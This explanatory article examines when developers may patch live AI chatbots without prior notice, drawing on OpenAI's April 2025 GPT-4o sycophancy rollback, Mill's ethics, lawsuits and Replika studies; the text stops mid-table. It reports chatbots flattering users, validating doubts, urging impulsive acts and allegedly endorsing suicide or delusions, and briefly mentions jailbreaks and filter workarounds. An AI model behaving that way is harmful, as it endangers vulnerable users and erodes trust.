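# Emergency safety patching of deployed AI systems: when a developer may change a live model's behaviour without prior notice to users

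## What is an emergency safety patch, and how is one made?

An emergency safety patch is an urgent change that a developer makes to a live AI system, before telling users, to reduce a serious risk. Developers can do this because most people use AI that runs on computers the developer controls. With a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the app on a user's phone does little more than send messages and show the replies. A change on the developer's side can affect the next reply without the user installing or agreeing to anything, and the user may not know about it.

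Developers can therefore correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once, but they can also change overnight something that people have built their work or habits around. The usual safeguard against that is prior notice, which means telling users about a change before it takes effect. People disagree about when a credible risk to life justifies skipping it. A risk is credible when there is evidence, short of proof, that a model's behaviour is contributing to deaths or serious injury, or soon will.

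A developer can patch only the copies of a model that it controls. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model produces, and anyone can then run a copy. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models already in use, excludes such models because the developer has almost no way to enforce a restriction on them.

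### How it differs from other changes

Most changes to hosted models are planned. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes to ChatGPT, gave users 90 days' warning on 28 May 2026 that the model o3 would leave the product. On 22 January 2026, the log announced a more conversational default personality for another model. Changes like these could wait a week without hurting anyone. A developer makes an emergency patch when it judges that waiting would be dangerous.

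The word "patch" comes from computer security. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use it for a change to installed software that corrects security or functionality problems or adds capabilities. They separate routine patching from emergency patching, which is for a crisis such as a severe flaw or one that attackers are already exploiting. Even in an emergency, they suggest trying the fix on a few machines first, for between a few minutes and a few hours. The organisation that runs the software decides when to install the fix. With a hosted AI model, the developer makes that decision for the users.

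An emergency safety patch also usually addresses a different kind of fault from a security fix. A security fix closes a hole in code that an attacker could use, and engineers can often test whether the hole is closed. A safety patch may address how a model talks to ordinary people, without any attacker involved, and that kind of tendency is a matter of degree. The two can overlap. If people find a trick that gets weapon designs out of a model, a filter against the trick is both a security fix and a safety patch.

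O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment correction" for any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. Their list ranges from blocking particular users to switching the model off, and includes limits on how often people can call it, restrictions on its capabilities and bans on certain uses. Most emergency safety patches are restrictions on capabilities, so the service keeps running but behaves differently. A shutdown goes further than a patch and is more obvious and more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break the applications that other companies have built on a model, and that in some industries the interruption could itself cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then.

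A developer can also combine the two. In July 2025, a change to code outside the model fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began posting abuse on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the faulty code ran for 16 hours before the company temporarily switched the bot off on X. The company then removed the code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

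Holding a model back before release differs from patching a live one. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) covers one such case, OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had no users who could be surprised by a change.

### The parts a developer can change

A message to a chatbot passes through several components before it gets a reply, and a developer can intervene at each one. These components differ greatly in how quickly the developer can change them and in how much else each change affects.

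The quickest way to make a patch is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. Because the prompt is ordinary text, an engineer can rewrite it in minutes and deploy the new version the same day, without retraining the model.

Predicting how a new sentence will change the model's behaviour is much harder. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, that capped the length of its messages to make it less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had turned up no problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. An instruction about how to answer a suicidal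 user, written in one night, will have had far less testing than that.

Users can see such an edit only if the developer makes its prompts public. xAI leaves Grok's visible, and in February 2025 people on X noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company told them it had reverted the line as soon as they pointed it out. Where the prompt is secret, users can judge only from the replies, which vary even without an edit. Anthropic had two other faults in Claude Code that spring, and at first could not easily separate users' complaints about them from normal feedback. A single user comparing today's answer with last week's has much less evidence than Anthropic did.

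A safety classifier is a separate program that labels messages or answers as risky, so that the system can block them or handle them differently. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two kinds, which differ in how fast a developer can change them. Engineers build the traditional kind by training a program on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The program never receives the written policy behind those labels, so adding a rule requires new examples and retraining. The newer kind is a language model that reads the policy alongside the text and reasons about whether the policy forbids it, so staff can change a rule by rewriting the policy. OpenAI uses an internal tool of this kind and can update its policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier.

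OpenAI found, however, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still judge more accurately than a model that works from the policy alone. The model's reasoning also takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the text that the slower reasoning model examines. A new written rule has no effect on messages that the small classifiers don't select.

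A classifier is in one respect more precise than a prompt, because it affects only the conversations it flags. A user whose message falls under the new rule will get a refusal or an unusually cautious answer. Other users will see no difference, and even a user who is refused cannot tell how old the rule is.

A safety router sends some messages to a different, more cautious model. If that model is already running, the developer needs to change only the rule that decides which messages go there. The change affects only the rerouted conversations, but it can be large, and an attentive user may well notice when a model with a different manner takes over partway through. A router can also serve as a temporary fix. In 2025, OpenAI used one for conversations that showed acute distress until it had retrained its default model to handle them as well as the model they were routed to.

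The weights are the slowest part to change. The developer first trains the finished model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own responses, scores them, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and tests the result. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Training can change a tendency that instructions only suppress, but it acts on the whole model, so an adjustment meant for one kind of conversation can affect others. It is also a limited way to remove dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from harmful outputs without deleting the capability behind them.

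Rollback, the return to an earlier version, also replaces the weights but needs no new training. The developer knows how the older version behaves because people have already used it. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Rollback also removes any improvements introduced along with the fault. It requires an earlier version without the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues consider cases where a developer cannot be sure an earlier version is free of it and has to withdraw several versions together.

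### Silent updates, and why a product name settles little

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call an update silent when it materially changes how a live AI system behaves towards its users and the provider has not publicly disclosed it. Disclosure counts only if it ties the change to a specific named version and a date, so a note that promises "improvements" would not qualify.

They sort changes by where in the service they happen. The model layer is the weights, which a developer can alter by further training or by storing the numbers at lower precision to save computing. The system layer consists of the prompts, classifiers, routers, search and other tools around the weights, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. The surface layer is how people reach the model. The chatbot may behave differently from the API, which is the connection other companies' software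 uses to reach the same model. The service may also swap one model for another mid-session.

Almost all the changes a developer can make quickly are to the system layer, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer. A one-line prompt edit that changes how a chatbot responds to thousands of people in crisis may therefore not trigger obligations that a newly trained model would.

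An emergency safety patch is a silent update until the developer publishes what it changed, in which version and on what date. Many silent updates are unrelated to emergencies. On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two of its settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies, and it mistakenly reduced the time at a third setting too. The model's weights and the name shown to users stayed the same. OpenAI's release notes record the reductions in an entry dated 4 February.

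Product names are generally a poor guide to which version of a model is running. "GPT-5" is a product line. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and a developer can replace the snapshot behind a product name without changing the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers programmers a model called deepseek-chat, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Most people who use chatbots never see a snapshot identifier, and none of the seven chatbot operators in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running.

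In August 2024, a new version of GPT-4o answered questions in ChatGPT under the old name for about a week before OpenAI confirmed the change, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update*. In the release note, OpenAI joked about "bug fixes and performance improvements" but acknowledged that it did not yet have a good method for measuring and describing how a model's answers had changed. This suggests that some notices are thin partly because developers do not know what to write, though some developers may also be reluctant to disclose changes.

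Even a snapshot identifier specifies only the model's weights, and the filters and instructions around them can still vary. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model can behave differently depending on which service a customer uses.

### The correction of GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented urgent correction of a live chatbot began with an update that nobody at OpenAI expected to cause trouble. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the event, describes what happened in detail.

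OpenAI started to roll out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and more attention to user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). In some cases, the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that this happened generally.

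OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to extract something harmful, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. None of the evaluations for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only warning came from expert testers, who talked with the model before release and reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over those testers.

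OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A release note dated 25 April mentioned memory, science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, and admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. None of this would have prepared users for a chatbot that, as OpenAI later described it, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. More notice would have been only limited help, since OpenAI could not have described a fault that its own tests had missed.

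By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Someone extracted the old and new wording from ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) published the comparison. The company had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model back overnight, and Altman said paying users would follow later on Tuesday (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

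OpenAI changed the prompt first because that was quick. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, and OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. In the meantime, a few sentences in the prompt could remove much of the harm, though not its cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights, and prompting alone will not easily undo it. Souppaya and Scarfone call a measure like Sunday's an emergency mitigation, a temporary step taken before a proper fix is ready, and they advise organisations to plan in advance for replacing it.

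The first public explanation of the fault was wrong. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote the next day that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had "found an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers told Willison it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt still served as a stopgap. A developer can therefore reduce a fault before understanding it, which is much of the appeal of changing the prompt. But because the developer may not yet understand the fault, what it tells users in the first hours may need correcting.

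OpenAI did tell users some of what was happening. Altman had said on X that short-term fixes were coming, some of them that day, but not what they would be. McLaughlin described the prompt change after it had taken effect. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the fuller account on 2 May, in which it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

The correction fits the definition of an emergency safety patch in its speed and order of events, but it is less clear how serious the risk was. OpenAI wrote that behaviour like this can raise safety concerns, including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It named no death or injury, and did not present the prompt change or the rollback as a response to one.

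## Why might a risk to life justify acting before telling users?

A developer with reason to think its chatbot is contributing to deaths has a much stronger case for changing the model before telling users than OpenAI had with GPT-4o in April 2025. The argument for allowing this is a version of an older argument about when you may stop someone for their own good.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote, an onlooker may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because he does not want to fall into the river. An onlooker who has time to warn him should normally do that instead and let him decide.

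For a chatbot with a dangerous fault, prior notice is the equivalent of shouting. The argument for skipping it goes roughly like this:

- The harm is death or serious injury, which nobody can undo.
- The fault is already affecting people, so some of them will come to harm while the developer waits for a notice period to end.
- The change will lower the risk.
- No less intrusive step would work in time.
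- So the developer may make the change before telling users.

If a developer leaves a lethal fault in place for a fortnight, it cannot undo any deaths that result. An unnecessary patch is usually easier to correct, because the developer can restore the old behaviour the next day, though by then the change may have upset people who relied on it. This difference is a reason to act on weaker evidence than the developer would want for an ordinary change.

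A developer can be much less sure of helping than the onlooker, who knows that the man is safer on the bank. An overnight edit to a system prompt is partly a guess. For example, an instruction to refuse all talk of suicide might stop the model from encouraging it, but would also turn away people who had nobody else to talk to that night.

The developer also has to consider gentler options, such as rerouting only the risky conversations or displaying a warning that the chatbot agrees with people too readily. A warning leaves users the most freedom, but someone who trusts the chatbot more than their family may ask the chatbot whether to believe it.

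Mill would not have accepted the argument in every case. The bridge in his example is definitely unsafe. Where there is only a danger, he thought people should be warned and left to decide whether to take the risk. A credible risk to life is not a certainty, so on a strict reading Mill's rule calls for only a warning. He made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Those exceptions cover many of the people a chatbot might harm, but a developer often cannot tell who they are.

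The number of users complicates Mill's distinction between certainty and danger. A fault that gives each user a tiny chance of harm is only a danger to any one of them, but if hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot, it is nearly certain to harm someone. The developer does not know who that will be, so it has to change the model for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls a measure impure paternalism when the group it interferes with is larger than the group it protects. An emergency patch fits this definition because most of the users it affects were never at risk.

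The same entry describes soft paternalism, which lets the onlooker hold the man only long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, the onlooker must let him go. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held a similar view. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes him as saying that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is necessary. An emergency patch fits this view well as a temporary hold, but whether the hold may outlast the emergency is a separate dispute.

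### How a developer differs from a bystander

Unlike the passing onlooker in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a developer built the model, profits from its use and can see more of that use than anyone else. If the model is contributing to deaths, patching it is more like ceasing to injure someone than like rescuing a stranger. Most people think the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to rescue, so a developer may be obliged to act where an onlooker would only be permitted to.

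Lawyers for people who say chatbots harmed them make a related argument, using claims that nobody could make against a passer-by. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie says these plaintiffs typically allege that the product's design was defective or that the company failed to warn them, and also that the company had a duty to put reasonable safeguards in place.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December.

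Mill's reasoning applies differently from case to case. Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23, and a suit blames his death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Because he was an adult, Mill's rule would have called only for a warning, unless his state of mind fell within one of the exceptions. Another suit is closer to Mill's bridge example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. If they are right, she presumably did not want to die and did not know that she was in danger.

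Mill would have let an onlooker restrain a child even when the danger was uncertain, and Mathias Habib was 15. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for it, came up 32 times in three sessions. A classifier that looks for explicit talk of suicide could easily miss a conversation like that. Even a developer that knew about the case might not have had an effective quick patch.

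Sometimes the person at risk is not the user. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT validated a former tech worker's belief that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him. He killed her and then himself. A patch that might have protected her would not have been paternalistic towards him. Mill held that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing to commit a crime may step in to prevent it.

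On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, in separate but coordinated cases. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states say that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that the harms were foreseeable (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida, which had already sued in June, is asking the court for several things, including a ruling that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

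OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections". It said that no system can be perfect, but that it would keep building safeguards with the help of experts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contains the full statement. Some of those protections are recent. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the newer version is any less dangerous.

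A different case concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has denied that it could have known what the gunman planned, or that it had a duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That defence concerns one user's intentions, and a developer would find it harder to claim it did not know about a pattern across thousands of conversations in its own records.

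OpenAI contests the plaintiffs' allegations, but a developer does not need a verdict before it patches a model. A family's letter with transcripts attached could be enough to make a risk credible, if the developer finds the same behaviour when it tests the model.

Unlike the onlooker in Mill's bridge example, a developer has its own interests in the system it changes. It could describe an unpopular or cost-saving change as a safety measure. With dozens of lawsuits pending, it might also prefer that nobody learn when a fault began and ended. Mill thought that the power to prevent wrongdoing was "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom can look like an opportunity for some offence. He was writing about governments, but a company that can declare its own emergencies has a similar temptation to abuse that power.

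### Could users agree in advance?

People sometimes agree in advance that someone may act without asking them at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that closely fits chatbots. Knowing that any of us may become depressed, we might all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide, so that others can find out whether we are depressed and try to treat it.

A developer could apply the idea by publishing a policy on emergency patches. It would state what evidence is enough to declare an emergency, which parts of the service the developer may change, how long the changes may last, and when it will tell users. Anyone who read the policy before signing up would have agreed to changes without prior notice within those limits.

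OpenAI has published something like this for a different intervention, reporting users to the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out how the company deals with threats of violence, and Rijo (2026) summarises the rule on referrals in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, method and time. Trained staff review the automated flags in context. Users who know this can take it into account when deciding what to type.

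Most users have agreed only to vague terms of service, which they accepted when they opened an account. This is weak evidence that they consent to emergency patches, because few people study such terms and those who object can only go without the service. A general right to change the service would also cover changes that save the company money, so accepting it doesn't show specific consent to emergency changes.

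Mill's views on contracts are another reason to read such consent narrowly. He thought that no one should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his future freedom in a single act. Terms of service are far less drastic, but a clause that waived any say over all later changes would also give up some future freedom in a single act. A user's acceptance also doesn't count as consent from other people, such as Suzanne Adams, who had no part in whatever terms her son accepted.

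Advance consent therefore supports writing a specific policy but gives little support for relying on the small print. Where no such policy exists, the argument depends on what users would have agreed to if asked. Most would probably accept a same-day fix to a chatbot that was contributing to deaths, but there is little reason to think they would also agree never to be told about it.

### What a delay could cost: an invented example

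Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and a fault that contributes to one grave harm for every 10 million users each week. These invented numbers give 50 grave harms a week. If the developer holds back a finished patch to give users 14 days' notice, the fault contributes to about 100 grave harms in the meantime. With one day's notice, it contributes to about 7.

This assumes that the patch works perfectly and causes no harm itself. For a more realistic patch, the net harm from delaying is the difference between the rate of harm it prevents and the rate it causes, multiplied by the number of users and the length of the delay.

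| What the patch does | Net harms avoided by skipping 14 days' notice | Net harms avoided by skipping one day's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents every harm | 100 | about 7 |
| Prevents half of them | 50 | about 4 |
| Prevents half, and causes one new harm per 40 million users a week | 25 | about 2 |
| Prevents half, and causes one new harm per 20 million users a week | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents half, and causes one new harm per 10 million users a week | −50 | about −4 |

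A patch that works only half the time still saves 50 people from grave harm in two weeks, which is a strong reason not to wait. There is no such reason if the patch causes as much harm as it prevents. In the last row, skipping the notice period leaves users worse off because a harmful patch reaches them two weeks sooner.

Side effects matter more when the developer is unsure that the fault is real. Suppose a patch would prevent 50 cases of harm in a fortnight if the fault is real, but would cause 25 cases whether or not it is. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault is real, the patch would prevent 15 cases on average, so the developer should not rush it out. If the chance were 80%, the patch would be worth rushing because it would prevent 40 cases on average.

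A real developer would not know any of these rates with confidence. Among 500 million people, some will die by suicide every week whatever the chatbot does, and working out which deaths it contributed to could easily take longer than any notice period. The example is more useful for comparing options than for predicting deaths. Cutting the notice from 14 days to one prevents about 93% of the harm caused by waiting, though seven grave harms are still a lot to accept for a day's warning. A notice published with the patch adds no delay, so it avoids that harm.

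### Why urgency seldom excuses silence

Mill's onlooker can explain himself while he is still holding the man's arm. Similarly, the developer of a hosted chatbot can give users simultaneous notice, which they receive as the change takes effect. It can put a banner in the app, add a line to its public changelog or show a message in the affected conversations, all at almost no cost. A developer might skip prior notice because a patch is urgent, but that urgency is no reason to tell users nothing once the patch is running.

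Mill thought the law could require sellers to label poisons without violating anyone's liberty, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that a drug is dangerous. The same goes for someone who has been taking medical or emotional advice from a faulty chatbot. A patch corrects only future replies, so if earlier answers may have been harmful, users need to know so that they can reconsider anything they did on that advice. In the epilepsy case, as the parents describe it, a better answer the following week would not have helped a patient who was already following the old schedule.

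The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interfering with that person's liberty or autonomy. If users have a right to know about changes that affect them, a developer that patches a model without telling them interferes with them twice, by changing the service and by hiding the change. The danger to life may justify the change, but the developer needs another reason to hide it.

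An emergency notice need not explain what caused the problem. Developers have reason to hesitate before offering an explanation, because a hasty one can be wrong, as OpenAI's first one about GPT-4o was. The notice can say that the developer has changed how the model responds to people in distress, when the change began and that a fuller account will follow. Developers can write most of this in advance. If staff still need an hour or two to approve the wording, the developer should apply the patch first and send the notice as soon as it is ready.

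A notice might also alarm someone who is already unwell. This is a good reason to word it carefully, and perhaps to keep it out of a conversation with a person in crisis, but the developer can still publish it elsewhere. The developer may also fear giving plaintiffs' lawyers a useful date, but silence for that reason protects the company and does not make users safer.

A developer has a stronger case for withholding details when people are trying to defeat the safeguard. If it has blocked a trick that got weapon designs out of its model, it should not publish the trick, the words that trigger the filter or the score at which a message is blocked. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general already complain that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around.

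Ordinary users rarely need those details. If the developer announces that on a certain date it tightened its limits on questions about explosives, a chemistry teacher will understand why the chatbot no longer helps with one of her lessons. An attacker will learn little more from the announcement than from his first refused request.

Occasionally, even announcing that a patch exists can help attackers, because the same trick might still work on another company's model or on a version the developer has not yet fixed. The developer then has a reason to delay public notice, but only until those models are fixed. This reason would not have justified silence about GPT-4o's flattery, which was a problem in ordinary conversations that nobody was trying to exploit.

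### Limits that OpenAI announced in advance

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about weapons and violence. The limits were to start rolling out "in the next few weeks", so users heard about them before they took effect.

OpenAI's announcement was fairly specific. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, including what weapons an attacker used and how he got them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several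 such chats (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

These limits also concern a risk to life, which OpenAI treats as real. In the same post, it disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many conversations the referrals came from. But OpenAI was making more than two referrals a day, so it clearly thought some of its users were dangerous, and it still announced the new limits in advance.

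OpenAI was tightening rules on a danger that it already had other ways of handling, including referrals to the police. It was not responding to a sudden fault with a fix ready to deploy. Giving notice endangers lives only when it delays a safeguard that is ready to use. If engineers need another three weeks to build and test a feature that ends violent chats, the company can announce it today without prolonging the risk to anyone.

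Advance warning gave anyone planning an attack a few weeks to ask questions under the old rules. OpenAI may have judged this a small danger, since it acknowledged that some of the detail it was removing is available elsewhere online. The notice was also imprecise about timing, so a user whose chat ended abruptly in mid-November could have read it and still not known whether the new limits applied to their account yet.

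## What harm can an unannounced change do?

A sudden change to a chatbot can distress people who rely on it and break products that other companies have built on the same model. Most of the research on distress concerns a change to the companion app Replika in February 2023 and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. Neither company was responding to deaths, but Replika's developer acted in a hurry to protect minors and did not warn its users, so its change is probably the closest well-studied case to an emergency safety patch.

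### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika offers a chatbot that can act as a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. About half of its users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and subscribers could use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, including for adults, so chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

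*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version.

The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to label their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 per day, but many that seemed joyful were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither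 the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but still made up only 0.65% of the total, up from 0.13%. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious conditions such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, so software that searches for worrying words can overstate how many people are unwell. Of those 34 posts, 32 blamed the struggle on changes to the writer's Replika.

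### Comparing Replika with ChatGPT

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard's news service, summarises a larger study that De Freitas and his colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after two updates. One update removed erotic role-play from Replika, and the other brought GPT-5 to ChatGPT, where users found it colder than its predecessor.

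| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance |
| Old version available again | After seven weeks, for existing users | Within days, as an option |
| Negative posts | Rose from 13% to 38% | Rose from 20% to 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row covers only posts in which someone expressed a loss, for example by writing that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". A fifth of these posts mentioned mental health, not a fifth of all the posts or of Replika's users. The researchers looked for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", and De Freitas stresses that these are features of language, not clinical assessments.

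The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points after Replika's unannounced change and by 13 points after OpenAI's advertised one. This comparison can't show that notice halved the damage, because the cases differed in other ways. Replika sells intimacy, while OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the two apps attract different people. Losing a sexual relationship is also different from getting a cooler tone. And because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, it had already met the protesters' main demand for most of the 30 days after GPT-5's launch. Replika's users had no such relief during the study period.

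The two events also did not differ clearly in how much notice users got. OpenAI had advertised the new model, but Ingram writes in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that people attached to the old ones lost them "without warning". To measure the effect of notice, a company would have to make the same change for two similar groups of users and tell only one group beforehand. It could do this safely with a planned change, such as a new default personality.

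The size of the reaction is also uncertain. The 2024 study found that negative Replika posts rose by about 11 percentage points, less than half the later figure for the same event. Both studies found a clear rise, but the estimate evidently depends heavily on which posts researchers include and how they label them. Reddit posters are also likely to be heavy users, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than average.

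Words like "grief" can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of relationships with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with them, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

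### Experiments on a chatbot's identity

De Freitas and colleagues first asked how much Replika mattered to its users. In a survey of 101 people from Replika forums, respondents reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In another survey, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. Replika scored 64, above a favourite car, app or game character but below a pet, which scored 75.

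The researchers attribute the distress to what they call identity discontinuity, a user's feeling that the chatbot is no longer the same one. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users soon after the change. Those who saw a bigger change in their chatbot's identity reported more mourning and worse well-being. But someone who was already low might be more inclined to feel that a companion had changed, so De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment.

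They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would think and act as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation and now rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. These are the average ratings for mourning, out of 100:

| | No way back | Option to return to the original |
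|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

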